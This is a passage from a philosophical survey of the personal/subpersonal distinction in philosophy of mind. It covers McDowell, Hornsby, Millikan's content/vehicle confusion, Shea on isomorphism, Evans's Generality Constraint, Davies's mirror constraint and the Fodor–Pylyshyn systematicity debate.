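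Scientists nevertheless describe the nervous system as if it interpreted clues and drew conclusions. McDowell objected only to taking these descriptions as literally true. If frogs contained nothing but uniform jelly, their skill at catching food would be a mystery, and nobody knows how to connect their internal machinery with that skill except by describing the machinery in this way. Such a description can still be wrong. For example, one that credited the frog's eye with recognising wings and legs would conflict with the physiology.

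His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The machinery inside an animal responds only to structure, so the content that scientists ascribe to its states is "as if" content.
2. Animals, including people, have real dealings with content.
3. If real content consisted in "as if" content, we would have reason to doubt that it was real.
4. An account of the machinery can therefore explain what enables an animal to be informed of things, but not what being informed consists in.

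McDowell could then grant that Dennett's bold hypothesis may be right and that we are conscious "in virtue of" realizing the flow chart, provided that this phrase refers to a cause. The flow chart would describe what makes consciousness possible in us without defining consciousness. McDowell did not think that this left anything for an immaterial soul to do. We understand what it is for a frog to be in touch with its surroundings by considering how frogs live, and he thought we could understand human experience by considering how humans live.

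McDowell held that if a scientist kept a brain in a vat and made it go through the same motions as a thinking person's brain, this alone would give us no reason to believe that there was a mind in the vat. This consequence of his view is hard to accept, though he allowed that a brain that had once belonged to a living person might be different. Some people feel that things must at least seem some way to the brain, but McDowell replied that we might as well say this of an electronic calculator.

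The first step of the argument is the most doubtful. McDowell supports it by saying that the states of the machinery mean nothing to the machinery. But the words in a book have a meaning even though they mean nothing to the book. A defender could answer that the words mean something because people read them, whereas nobody reads the states of a frog's brain. This won't convince philosophers who think that an inner state can get its content from its biological function, without any reader. If they are right, the content in the machinery is real, and the third step gives no reason to reject a constitutive account.

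### Hornsby on what a person can do

Hornsby reaches a similar position by considering action. A woman gets on a bus because she thinks it goes to Westminster. If she had thought differently, she would have taken another bus. Hornsby sees nothing puzzling in this. She thinks the puzzle about how thoughts can affect bodies arises only when philosophers look for the effect among events inside the woman.

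Hornsby's example is René Descartes, who held that the soul moves the body by moving a gland in the brain. When a woman moves her hand, her soul must will the hand to move, because most people know nothing about the gland and so can't will it to move. The soul would then need either a magical power to move the hand at a distance or knowledge of how the gland affects the hand. Hornsby argues that the same dilemma arises if we replace the soul with a piece of brain. Only the woman herself can move her hand because she wants to, and if we ask how she does it, the answer is that she just can.

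Physicalists can give a good reply, that the woman's trying to move her hand is an event in her brain, but she is the one who tries. In the same way, somebody's vote may be a mark on a piece of paper, though the paper doesn't vote. So they don't have to say what the piece of brain wants or knows. Hornsby expects a reply of this kind, and answers that such accounts still leave out the person who acts. This is true of a description that mentions only brain events, but it doesn't show that the woman's trying isn't one of those events.

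On Hornsby's view, psychologists can still investigate which properties of the brain enable people to move their hands, recognise faces or understand speech. They may also treat parts of the brain as if they had beliefs, much as her word processor behaves as if it believed that she wanted a capital letter after every full stop. She thinks Dennett went wrong in the 1970s when he began to treat people's beliefs in the same way.

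### Why the machinery need not match the concepts

If inner machinery only enables thought, it has to support what a thinker can do, but, as with functional analysis, it doesn't need one part for each concept, and its parts don't have to combine as the concepts do. People's thoughts are systematic, in that someone who can think that the dog chased the cat can normally also think that the cat chased the dog. Hornsby sees no reason to expect that examining the brain will reveal the same system there.

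Like Dennett, she can therefore resist the network argument of Ramsey, Stich and Garon without finding separable beliefs inside people. She denies that subpersonal facts mirror what we say about people's states of mind, so she can accept that human memory works like Network A and still hold that people have beliefs. She could also accept the discovery of a language of thought in the brain.

However, the distinction between enabling and constitutive explanation does not by itself rule out mirroring. Someone could accept everything McDowell says about frogs and still claim that only machinery with matching parts could enable a creature to think with concepts. McDowell's remark about jelly commits him to some limit on what the machinery can be like, but he does not say how much structure it needs or what kind. His view removes one reason for expecting a match, the idea that a description of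 the machinery should also be an account of what thinking is. Other reasons would need separate answers.

### Does Dennett's distinction support this view?

McDowell and Hornsby both present themselves as defending a distinction that Dennett discovered. In *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Drayson argues that they have added to it. She places them in a "Pittsburgh school" influenced by Wilfrid Sellars, who separated the space of reasons, where we ask whether a thought is justified, from the space of causes. According to Drayson, these philosophers put personal explanations in the space of reasons and subpersonal explanations in the space of causes. Dennett wanted to show that explanations in terms of a person's parts could also be psychological. His distinction does not specify how the two kinds of explanation are related.

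Drayson also distinguishes the claim that personal explanations are independent of scientific ones from the claim that the states they refer to are not physical. Donald Davidson accepted the first claim but rejected the second, because he thought that each particular mental event was also a physical event. McDowell and Hornsby accept both. So even if explanations in terms of reasons can't be replaced, we would need a further argument to show that thoughts are not events in the brain.

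Hornsby could reply that a philosophical distinction loses its point outside the theory it belonged to. Dennett did say in his 1969 book that identifying mental things with physical ones made no sense. But as Drayson notes, when he introduced the distinction he also recommended neutrality about what exists, so the book gives some support to each side.

A better reply is that McDowell's argument doesn't depend on what Dennett meant. He drew his conclusion from the difference between a frog and its parts, and it would be just as plausible if Dennett had never written about persons. Drayson's description of the school also doesn't fit his essay very well. She says its members treat subpersonal explanations as non-psychological, for example as physiological. But McDowell gives an important place to information-processing explanations, while denying that the information is literally there. Drayson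 is still right that the distinction doesn't prove his view. The enabling/constitutive contrast also requires less than he and Hornsby believe, because a person's thought could be a brain event even if no description of the brain explained what made it that thought.

### Changing the part and watching the whole

Matteo Colombo argues more directly against McDowell and Hornsby in *Constitutive relevance and the personal/subpersonal distinction* (2012). He distinguishes enabling from constitutive relevance, and holds that facts about subpersonal states can be constitutively relevant. His argument draws on the philosopher Carl Craver's test for whether something is a working part of a mechanism. *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* explains that Craver requires the thing to be a part of the whole, and that intervening on either one can change the other.

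Suppose researchers disturb activity in one region of a man's brain and he starts making mistakes in mental arithmetic. When they leave the region alone and give him sums to do, its activity rises. The region therefore passes Craver's test in both directions. Removing the air from the room would also stop the arithmetic, but the air fails the test because it isn't part of the man and giving him a harder sum would make no noticeable difference to it. The test thus separates the working parts of a mechanism from background conditions that only have to be in place.

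The test is controversial. In an ideal intervention, researchers change one thing and see whether this changes another, without affecting the second thing in any other way. Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini objected in 2017 that this is impossible when one thing is part of the other. The activity in the man's brain is part of his doing arithmetic, so giving him a sum changes both at once. Craver, Glennan and Povich restated the account in response to such critics in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, but Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, again concludes that the requirements on interventions can't be met in both directions.

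McDowell has a reply even if the test works perfectly. The cells in the frog's eye that react to specks would presumably pass it, since destroying them would stop the frog from noticing specks and showing the frog a speck would activate them. McDowell denied that describing such cells tells us what it is for the frog to see, though he never disputed that they are part of what makes its vision work. Craver uses "constitutive" much as Salmon did, for the components responsible for a capacity in a particular system. An experiment on one frog can't show that every creature able to notice specks must have cells like these.

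Colombo also asks whether knowledge of subpersonal facts can inform explanations of what people do. His case is stronger here, and McDowell's own example supports it. Before anyone studied the frog's eye, we might have said that the frog jumped because it saw a bug. Afterwards we would say that it saw a moving speck. This explains the frog's behavior better, and physiologists helped us find it. McDowell can allow this because he expects the two kinds of inquiry to affect each other. Hornsby's claim that personal-level explanations come to an end without help from subpersonal facts is harder to defend.

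### A mind without levels

Rupert, in *Naturalism Meets the Personal Level*, accepts that people have beliefs, memories and conscious experiences but denies that there is a personal level. He argues that the best scientific models of behaviour mix such states freely with the processes that philosophers call subpersonal. A model of someone crossing a glass walkway, for instance, might include her belief that the glass will hold and an automatic fear response that slows her down. Both help to explain her steps, and the model works equally well whether or not we assign them to different levels. Rupert compares them to gases and solids, which have different causal properties but don't belong to separate levels of nature.

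Rupert considers several features that are supposed to mark out the personal level, such as being conscious or belonging to a whole organism. He thinks it shows very little that psychologists keep track of whole organisms, since they have to count the people in their experiments. In response to McDowell's frog example, he agrees that frogs' competence in their surroundings is interesting and that biologists can study it. But he says this doesn't imply a separate domain about which philosophers can learn important truths by reflection alone.

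One possible reply accepts less separation than Hornsby wants. Westfall, in *Constructing Persons*, holds that psychological states count as personal if they correspond to kinds of state recognised in folk psychology. The belief about the glass would then be personal even if it appeared in the same model as the fear response. Rupert could accept this use of the word "personal", but he would ask what scientists gain from it.

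McDowell can answer more directly that his argument doesn't need levels, only a distinction between what enables a frog to notice a speck and what noticing a speck consists in. A mixed model of the causes of the frog's behaviour explains what enables the noticing, but it may use the word "notice" without explaining what noticing consists in. Rupert concedes that philosophers who reject naturalism altogether may be unmoved by trends in cognitive science. But McDowell should worry about Rupert's point that reflection alone may not tell us what noticing consists in. McDowell's own account of the frog relied on facts about how frogs live and what their eyes respond to, which nobody discovered by reflection.

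### How the two kinds of explanation connect

When a man raises his arm to vote, we can explain the movement by saying that he wants the motion to pass or by describing the signals from his brain to his muscles. The interface problem is the question of how these two kinds of explanation are related. According to the 2026 conference abstract *Personal and Subpersonal Explanation*, José Bermúdez distinguished three approaches to it in 2005. Autonomists such as McDowell and Hornsby treat the two kinds of explanation as independent. Functionalists expect personal states to correspond to the states of subsystems. On the co-evolutionary approach, the two kinds of explanation develop together and correct each other.

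Autonomists seem to leave it as a coincidence that the man's muscles contract just when he has a reason to raise his arm. Sedivy (1995), in a critical notice of Dennett's later book *Consciousness Explained*, argues that we should resist the wish to connect the two explanations, and that the hard thing is to leave them unaligned and stop feeling that something is missing. McDowell can offer more, because an enabling explanation already connects them by explaining how a creature with such nerves and muscles can act on reasons at all. But this explains a general ability, not why these particular signals occurred when the man had this particular reason. A functionalist can say that the reason corresponded to one of the events that caused the signals.

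The 2026 abstract argues that there are several legitimate ways to relate the two kinds of explanation. Its evidence is that Dennett used different ones for pain, reasons and awareness in 1969. It concludes, against Drayson, that autonomists and functionalists are giving competing answers to the same problem. On this pluralist view, McDowell could be right about perception even if functionalists were right about reasons. But Dennett's use of three approaches does not show that any of them was correct, and a pluralist still needs a way to decide which approach suits which capacity.

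Functionalists and autonomists differ on how to settle whether Inspector Clouseau relied on his belief about the hotel or the one about the train. A functionalist can say that he relied on whichever belief corresponds to the inner event that led to his conclusion. An autonomist must either find the answer in something about Clouseau himself, such as how he would defend his conclusion if the butler challenged him, or agree with Dennett that there may be no answer. Even the functionalist needs only an inner event with the content that the hotel is closed. That event need not have separate parts for the hotel and for being closed.

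## What goes wrong when a representation is confused with what it represents?

Clouseau's thought is about a hotel and about being closed, but the event in his brain need not have separate parts for these. The assumption that it must can come from confusing a representation's content with its vehicle. Ruth Millikan described this confusion in *Perceptual Content and Fregean Myth* (1991), which begins with a remark by her small daughter. The girl had climbed into her mother's bed during the night, and in the morning she announced that she had seen her mother's dream. She apparently thought the dream was her mother's because it was in her mother's bed. She had confused where the dreaming happened with what she dreamed about.

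Adults rarely make that mistake, but Millikan thinks philosophers make subtler versions of it. She took up the subject again in *Content and Vehicle* (1993) and set out the argument at length in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000).

### The picture in the head

A straight oar looks bent in water. If you warm one hand, cool the other and put both in the same bucket of water, the water feels cold to the first hand and hot to the second. Many philosophers concluded from such cases that we directly perceive only an inner picture of the world, and that this picture really is bent, or really is cold at one hand and hot at the other.

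Millikan answers by comparing perception with belief. If a man wrongly believes that a shop is open, we say that he believes something false, not that he knows about an open inner shop. Similarly, someone to whom the oar looks bent need not be perceiving a bent inner oar. Millikan thinks the mistake of supposing there is an inner oar is tempting partly because English has the word "believe" for cases that may fall short of knowledge, but no everyday word for cases that may fall short of perception.

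Millikan objects that the theory treats having the inner picture as if it were the same as understanding it. A road map locked in a glove box guides nobody, because something has to react to a representation in the right way. Once we see this, we have no reason to assume that the representation must look like what it represents. The philosopher Gareth Evans raised a different objection, that the inner picture would need an inner eye to look at it, and so on without end. Millikan doesn't think this is the real problem, because philosophers introduced the picture to explain mistakes, and an inner eye that never made any would need no further pictures.

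Millikan distinguishes two forms of the confusion. "Content internalizing" is the mistake of assuming that a vehicle must have the properties it represents things as having, and "content externalizing" is the mistake of assuming that the vehicle's own properties must be part of what it represents. A reader of the printed sentence "The tomato is red" would make the first mistake by expecting the ink to be red, and the second by concluding from the black ink that the sentence describes something black. Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, treats this as a confusion of the personal and subpersonal levels and extends the warning to conceptual structure.

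### Order, constancy and detail

Nobody now thinks that a brain state must be red to represent red, but the same mistake is easier to make about time. A newspaper can report a fire on page 2 and the storm that caused it on page 5. Similarly, people can perceive one event before another yet perceive it as having happened second. Millikan cites a 1992 paper in which Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne described experiments showing this.

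Millikan finds traces of the mistake in Evans. Some philosophers had argued that blind people can't perceive space, because they touch the parts of an object one after another. Evans rightly replied that the brain could combine the information from these touches into one representation of the object's layout. But he called this representation "simultaneous", as if only things that exist together could represent things that exist together. He also considered a man born deaf who had learned to use "pulsating" and "continuous" for pressure on his skin. Evans was confident that the man would apply both words correctly to sounds as soon as he could hear. Millikan points out that the word "pulsating" represents pulsation without pulsating. The man's brain might also represent pulsation without pulsating, and might use quite different states for touch and for hearing. Evans may still have been right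 about what the man would say, but it would take an experiment to find out.

Millikan's example of constancy is the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that can be seen as facing either of two ways. The viewer's experience changes, but she also sees that the drawing has not changed. Christopher Peacocke concluded in 1983 that some inner sensation must have stayed the same. Millikan answers that the viewer sees that the drawing has stayed the same, not that a sensation has. She compares Peacocke to a man who looks out of an ordinary window and thinks he is watching a 3D film. Whenever he sees that something has stayed the same, he assumes that an image on a nonexistent screen has too. The brain might instead construct its representations piece by piece, as it needs them, and Millikan thinks only empirical research can settle whether it does.

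Inner pictures would also have to be complete in ways that experience is not. A picture of a speckled hen has a definite number of speckles, but we can imagine a speckled hen without imagining how many it has. Millikan applies this to hearing. A woman without perfect pitch who can tell a tone of 440 hertz from one of 442 may hear only that the second is higher. It doesn't follow that she hears the exact pitch of each tone, even though two strings can't differ in pitch unless each has an exact pitch. Millikan cites Oliver Selfridge's observation that the nervous system can distinguish a wider range of stimuli by adapting to them, but loses information about their absolute intensity. The woman's brain may therefore contain nothing that represents the exact pitch of either tone.

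### Recognising the same thing again

Sameness matters more for the dispute about concepts, because people easily assume that using one concept on two occasions requires the same inner item to occur both times. Millikan distinguishes representing the same thing twice from representing it as the same. A woman who sees a man on the bus on Monday and again on Friday represents the same man twice, but if she fails to recognise him, she doesn't represent him as the same man. If she mistakes his twin for him, she represents two men as the same man.

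Millikan argues that even two exactly similar representations would not amount to recognition. In her imaginary example, Zak has lost part of his memory after a stroke. Each morning his doctor comes in wearing a name tag, and Zak greets him as Dr. Helm and correctly identifies him as his doctor. But Zak doesn't remember ever meeting him. We can tell that Zak doesn't recognise him partly because he responds the same way every day. A baby who recognises someone treats that person differently from before because of what happened last time.

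Millikan accepts that the similarity between two brain states may carry the information that they represent the same thing, but says that something must also use this information. Two bee dances side by side might together carry the information that two patches of nectar are 40 yards apart, but it doesn't follow that any bee can work this out.

On Millikan's view, to recognise that two representations are about the same thing is to be disposed to use them together. An animal might have one mental map showing its den and a source of water, and another showing its den and some lions. If it lines up the two maps at the den, it can learn that the lions are near the water and go elsewhere to drink. Millikan uses the term "sameness marker" for whatever feature of the maps controls how the animal lines them up.

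The marker could be a repeated item, like a name that occurs in two sentences, or something else, such as timing. Neuroscientists have found that cells in the brains of cats and monkeys tend to fire in step, within milliseconds, when they respond to different properties of one visible object. The brain may use this timing to mark that the object's colour and movement belong together. But as with a probe, the correlation doesn't show that the brain uses the timing, which could be a by-product. Millikan notes in *Images of Identity* that dark clouds carry information about rain without the sky thinking that it will rain. Researchers would have to show that the timing affects how the animal combines the information.

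Two representations of the same thing therefore need not be alike. When we hear a bird and see the treetop it is singing from, we automatically take the sound and the treetop to be in the same direction, although the states in the auditory and visual systems may have very little in common. Two occurrences of the same vehicle also need not represent the same thing, since the word "he" can refer to a different man each time.

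### Merging two files

Millikan's clearest alternative to repetition comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. In 1974 he pictured a man's knowledge as a map, with a dot for each individual the man knows about and a line from the dot for each fact about that individual. Suppose the man has one dot for Cicero and another for Tully, an old English name for the same Roman orator. When he learns that Cicero is Tully, he removes one dot and moves its lines to the other, rather than drawing a line between them. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in *Millikan and Her Critics*, compare this to merging two folders. Every line for a fact about the orator now starts from a single dot, so nothing has to be repeated to show that these facts concern one person.

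If a historian later tells him that Cicero was not Tully after all, the man has to remember or guess which facts came from which dot, because the map doesn't record this. Millikan concludes that a mistake about identity leaves the thinker with a confused idea as well as a false belief. When Millikan's mother was three, her father came home without his beard, and she insisted that he was Uncle Albert and was teasing her until he took out his pocket watch. Millikan thinks there is no clear answer to whether the child had thought that her father was being mean or that her uncle was.

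Millikan also uses the model against the logician Gottlob Frege. "Cicero is Tully" can be news to someone who already knows that Cicero is Cicero, and Frege inferred that thoughts using the two names differ in content. Millikan replies that they might differ only in their vehicles. Two dots would affect a thinker differently, and merging them would change how he thinks, even though both represent the same man. A follower of Frege could answer that two dots explain only why someone accepts one sentence and doubts the other, and that we also have to explain why doing so is reasonable. But this is a further argument, and Frege's conclusion does not follow from the difference in effects alone.

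Louise Antony rejects Millikan's account of confusion. Jewellers use the name "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Antony would say that someone who confuses the two has a mental word for each and falsely judges that jadeite is nephrite. According to Ryder and colleagues, Millikan replies that what counts as one mental word depends on how the thinker uses it, so such a judgment would in effect turn two words into one.

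Antony's view fits some cases better. A detective who has treated two suspects as one man can often sort out the evidence again after discovering the mistake. Millikan considers a mind that keeps a log of its identifications, like the "undo" function of a word processor, but finds it psychologically implausible. But people may keep at least a partial record. Millikan's point about vehicles doesn't depend on whether they do, because Antony also allows two different mental words for one thing.

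### A theory that needs a match

Millikan's own theory of content seems to conflict with this, because she holds that representations must map systematically onto what they represent, which sounds like the inner picture again.

Millikan's theory starts from biological functions. Roughly, a mechanism's function is whatever earlier mechanisms of its kind did that explains why the kind survived. Hearts survived because they pumped blood, so that is their function. A representation has a producer, which makes it, and a consumer, which uses it. For example, a beaver slaps its tail when there is danger, and other beavers take cover. This habit survived because it saved beavers from danger, which it could do only when there was danger, so Millikan says the slap represents danger. The beavers also needed oxygen to get away, but the slap doesn't represent oxygen, because its time and place vary with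 the danger and not with the oxygen.

If this theory is right, the states inside an animal have real content, and not just the "as if" content that McDowell allowed them.

Honeybees provide a clearer case of mapping. A bee that has found nectar dances in the hive, and the angle of her dance to the vertical corresponds to the angle between the nectar and the sun. If she turns her dance by 10 degrees, the direction she indicates also turns by 10 degrees. The range of possible dances matches the range of possible directions, even though the dance doesn't look like nectar and takes place in the dark on the surface of a honeycomb.

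### Why a mapping is too easy to find

In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea (2013) asks whether this mapping explains anything. He imagines two codes in which the number of waggles in a bee's dance indicates the distance to nectar. Real bees waggle for longer when the nectar is further away, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

| Waggles | Distance in the regular code | Distance in the scrambled code |
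|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 m | 75 m |
| 2 | 150 m | 300 m |
| 3 | 100 m | 60 m |
| 4 | 75 m | 150 m |
| 5 | 60 m | 100 m |

In the regular code, the distance is 300 metres divided by the number of waggles. The scrambled code follows no such rule, but it is still an isomorphism. Adding a waggle corresponds to an operation g that takes 75 metres to 300, 300 to 60, 60 to 150 and 150 to 100. This is a strange operation, but mathematically it is as good as any other. We can construct one for every one-to-one code. If I is the code and f is any operation on the dances, the matching operation on a distance y is

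g(y) = I(f(I⁻¹(y))).

We find the dance for that distance, change the dance, and see what distance the new dance stands for. There are 120 ways to pair five dances with five distances, and all of them preserve structure in this sense. The clock was different because we had decided in advance that the match must preserve addition. If nobody specifies which relations a match must preserve, claiming that one exists means only that the two sets have the same number of members. Claims about neural networks can have a similar problem.

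According to Shea, the watching bees' use of the dance selects one code. Suppose they fly 100 metres after seeing three waggles, and that in the past this helped the hive survive when there was nectar at that distance. Three waggles then represent 100 metres. If the bees had flown 60 metres instead, and had found nectar there often enough, the same dance would have represented 60 metres. The history of use determines the content, and the mapping results from this. Shea concludes that Millikan was wrong to treat the isomorphism as the basis of representation, but that her theory works without this claim. Ryder and colleagues report that Millikan largely agreed, saying she had meant a correspondence between natural relations all along.

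Natural relations matter most when a representation is new. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at exactly 84 degrees, but if the watching bees convert angles into directions systematically, that dance already has a content. In the regular code, six waggles would indicate 50 metres, but the scrambled code is a list with no entry for six. Millikan replied that arbitrary codes also allow new messages, and Shea accepts that a familiar angle and a familiar number of waggles can occur together for the first time.

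Some systems make use of the structure of their representations. Shea describes measuring several routes on a map of Oxford and taking the shortest. This works because distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground, and it would fail if the map's places were shuffled. He thinks bees don't use structure in this way, because each dance only has to be a reliable sign of one place. Millikan disagrees, because a dance that was right by accident would lead the other bees to the nectar just as well.

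Millikan's theory, which fixes an inner state's content by how the state is used, has some odd results. Paul Pietroski imagined a creature that responds to the light of dawn with an inner state that helps it avoid predators. On Millikan's theory, this state means that there are no predators in the direction of the light, even though the light triggers it. Millikan answers that a sign and what it represents often have a common cause, as with beliefs about the future. She adds that the example seems strange partly because it ascribes the content of a subpersonal state to the whole creature. This reply is fair, but she then needs to explain how the contents of inner states are related to what the creature itself thinks.

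### What the vehicle has to be like

Millikan can therefore require representations to match the world without making the mistake she warns against. The match is between a range of possible representations and a range of possible situations, and a representation need not share any visible property with its object. It also doesn't need a part for everything it represents. A bee's dance has no component that stands for nectar, because every dance in the system concerns nectar and only the direction and distance vary.

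Shea notes that three waggles in a bee's dance indicate that there is nectar 100 metres away, whatever the angle of the dance, whereas the words "is tall" state nothing until we add a name. On Millikan's theory, the thought that John is tall and the thought that Mary is tall must have different vehicles, but one vehicle need not be the other with a single component replaced.

Her account of recognition also requires something in the vehicles to mark which pieces of information belong together, because anyone who reasons about John has to combine separate pieces of information about him. The brain could do this by timing, by attaching everything to one dot, or by repeating a component that stands for John, but only the last would work like a name in a sentence.

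## Does conceptual thought need inner parts that match its concepts?

Gareth Evans gave philosophers one of their best reasons to expect a mechanism to mirror the concepts it makes possible. In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), he pointed out that someone who can think that John is bald and that Harry is happy can also think that John is happy and that Harry is bald. He called the general principle the Generality Constraint: whoever can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G. He regarded it as a condition on having thoughts at all, not just as something that is usually true of human beings.

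The constraint doesn't apply to everything that carries information. The philosopher Martin Davies imagined a creature that can detect a hawk diving on a beetle but not a beetle diving on a hawk. This limitation isn't odd in a detector. But if the creature had concepts of hawks, beetles and diving, and could think that the hawk was diving on the beetle, it should also be able to think that the beetle was diving on the hawk, even if it would never believe it.

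Philosophers disagree about how far the generality constraint extends. For example, it is unclear whether someone who can think that seven is prime and that John is bald must be able to think that seven is bald. *The generality of particular thought* criticizes two arguments for a strong version of the constraint and defends a weaker one. In *Varieties of the generality constraint*, Clapp and Duhau show that arguments go wrong when philosophers don't specify which version they are appealing to. A modest version is enough to support the case for mirroring, as long as thoughts recombine over a reasonable range of subjects and properties.

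Even then, the constraint applies to what a person can think, not to the person's inner parts. Evans preferred to describe a structured thought as several abilities exercised together, such as the ability to think about John and the ability to think of something as happy. Inferring inner parts from these abilities requires a further argument, and Evans had already provided a model for one in a 1981 article about language.

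### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 sentences. Every sentence containing "a" is about John, and every sentence containing "F" says that somebody is bald. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a philosopher's blog post, describes three theories of what a speaker of this language knows:

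| Theory | What it contains | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| List | A separate meaning for each whole sentence | 100 |
| Shared rules with a separate combining rule | One rule for each name, one for each predicate, and one for combining them | 21 |
| Shared rules with combining built in | One rule for each name, and one for each predicate that also covers how it combines with names | 20 |

All three theories assign the same meanings to the same hundred sentences, so we can't choose between them by asking a fluent speaker what the sentences mean. Evans proposed that a theory describes a speaker correctly only if she has a separate disposition for each of its rules. The theories then predict different patterns of learning and forgetting.

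If a speaker who relies on shared rules forgets what "a" means, she loses all ten sentences that contain it. If she also forgets "F", she loses 10 + 10 − 1 = 19 sentences, because one sentence contains both words. A speaker who relies on a list could lose that one sentence and keep the other 99. When the first speaker learns a new name from one sentence, she can understand it with all ten predicates, whereas the second has to learn the ten sentences separately.

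Such evidence could be very strong. Suppose an injury removes exactly the ten sentences that contain one particular word. There are about 17.3 trillion ways to choose ten sentences from a hundred, and only 20 of them fit this description. If the entries in a list failed independently and were equally likely to fail, an injury that removed ten of them would produce this pattern about once in 866 billion cases.

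Evans did not think the speaker believes the rules. Her grasp of the rule for "a" is what Stich would call subdoxastic, since she uses it only to speak and understand the language. Evans compared it to the state of a rat that has learned to avoid some food. A person who believes the food is poisonous can use that belief for many purposes, such as protecting her family or building up immunity with tiny doses, but the rat only avoids the food.

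*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* concludes that such a state isn't knowledge of any kind. This may be right, but the case for mirroring depends on whether the ten sentences about John have a common cause in the speaker, not on whether we call the state knowledge.

### The mirror constraint

Davies made this requirement explicit in 1987. According to his mirror constraint, if a theory uses one rule to derive the meanings of several sentences, a shared cause must help explain how the speaker understands those sentences. In the title of his article, he asks whether "a 5% difference" can matter, meaning the difference between 20 rules and 21.

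Davies also saw that patterns of forgetting can mislead us. He described a speaker who stores the list of a hundred meanings in a grid of memory cells, which we can picture as having a row for each name and a column for each predicate. Each cell needs two types of nutrient and loses its entry if it runs short of either. Suppose one nutrient flows along the rows and the other along the columns. If the supply to the row for "a" fails, the speaker loses exactly the ten sentences about John. He seems to have lost a rule for "a" even though he never had one. The odds of one in 866 billion don't apply here, because the entries no longer fail independently.

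Davies thought the problem was that the nutrients do not respond to the information in the cells, so he added a test based on revision. Suppose the speaker discovers that "a" refers to John's brother. If he has a single rule for "a", one change corrects all ten sentences. If he has only the grid, he must correct ten cells, regardless of how their nutrients flow. Revision can also distinguish between the two theories with shared rules, because changing a single combining rule would affect all hundred sentences, while changing the rule for one predicate would affect only ten.

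*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this solves the problem, since someone might invent another mechanism that makes the ten cells change together for the wrong reason. Davies has a fairly good answer. If a device corrects all the sentences about John, and only those, whenever the speaker learns something new about the name, it is a shared cause that does respond to information, though he would still have to explain what responding to information involves. Crispin Wright raised a related objection, that shared causes might show only that the speaker is sensitive to the form of words, not their meaning. Alexander Miller replied that a theory is about meaning if we accept it only when it yields the right meanings.

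### From concepts to a language of thought

Sentences are easier to divide into parts than thoughts are. In *Concepts, Connectionism, and the Language of Thought* (1991), Davies argued from our ordinary conception of thoughts, concepts and inference to the conclusion that thinkers have a language of thought. The concept expressed by "and" provides a simple illustration:

1. Anyone who has this concept finds certain inferences compelling without further argument. From "It is cold and it is dark" she infers "It is cold", and from "The shop is shut and the bus is late" she infers "The shop is shut".
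2. She finds them compelling because of their shared form, which is "P and Q, therefore P".
3. A shared cause must therefore help to produce all these inferences. Davies's name for this requirement is causal systematicity.
4. A single cause can act on many different thoughts in the same way only if the states that carry the thoughts share some property to which it responds.
5. This property plays the role of syntax, because it is a physical property that goes with an aspect of meaning and helps to determine what the state does. States with such properties form a language of thought.

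Davies also argued that connectionist networks do not normally work like this. If human brains are such networks, we have reason to doubt our conception of ourselves as thinkers. Ramsey, Stich and Garon reached a similar conclusion from the idea that beliefs are separable, whereas Davies started from what it takes to have a concept.

This argument still holds if we accept McDowell's distinction between enabling and constitutive explanation. In *Persons and their underpinnings* (2000), Davies allows inferences from facts about persons to facts about their parts, but says we find gaps when we try to explain persons using only subpersonal notions. Similarly, we can infer from the fact that a banknote is genuine that an authorized press printed it, although no description of the press would explain what money is.

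The argument may establish less mirroring than Fodor wanted. The shared property in the last step could be spread over a whole state, like a direction in a network's activations, rather than belong to a separate component. States could then share a cause without containing parts as distinct as the words of a sentence.

The third step also implies, uncomfortably, that neuroscientists could discover that no human being has ever had a thought. Someone who finds this absurd can conclude, without examining any brains, that ours must have the required structure, but this seems too easy a way to learn about brains. She can instead conclude that the third step requires too much of thinkers, which is roughly Hurley's conclusion.

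### The empirical argument

Davies argued from what we ordinarily mean by thinking. The best-known argument for a language of thought, in Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), relies instead on what best explains how people and animals actually think. Fodor and Pylyshyn compared connectionist networks with what they called Classical models. Both contain representations, but in a Classical model some representations are built out of others, and the model's operations depend on how those representations are built.

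A Classical system might represent the thought that John loves Mary by combining symbols for John, loving and Mary. It could then represent the thought that Mary loves John by reordering the same symbols. A network with one node for each whole thought could have a node for the first thought but not the second. Its designer could add the missing node, but nothing about this kind of network requires it. Fodor and Pylyshyn claimed that cognitive capacities are always systematic, so a good theory should explain why we don't find people who can think only one of the two thoughts.

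Martínez-Manrique, in *Systematicity and Conceptual Pluralism*, distinguishes the empirical claim that systematicity is pervasive from the explanatory claim that only a compositional system of representations could plausibly account for it. Together with a further claim about definitions, the two claims lead to a dilemma. If a network has no structured representations, it doesn't explain systematicity. If it has them, Fodor and Pylyshyn would say that it merely implements a Classical system, much as transistors implement a word processor. They did not think that finding networks of nerve cells in the brain would refute them, because they were asking about the states that represent the world, and a Classical system can run on a network.

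According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025), critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn commonly replied either that specialized networks could be more systematic than the pair had claimed, or that people were less systematic. Some also offered direct counterexamples. In 1990, for instance, David Chalmers trained a network to turn compressed codes for active sentences into codes for passive ones without first unpacking the words. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning fails, but that Chalmers's example and others like it do not refute their conclusion.

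The arguments of 1988 and 1991 lead to different conclusions about a network that was thoroughly systematic but had no matching inner structure. It would refute the 1988 claim that only structured representations could explain systematicity. Davies could accept that the network existed and conclude that it only seemed to think.

### Mycroft and Marlowe

Hurley took up this suspicion in 1998. She agreed that a person's thoughts have structure and can be recombined, but saw no reason to assume that the processes inside the person must have the same structure. That assumption looked to her like the confusion of content and vehicle that Millikan had warned against. Still, she took seriously the worry that a thinker without such inner structure would be a mere mimic, like a marionette, and tried to answer it without assuming that the structure exists inside the thinker.

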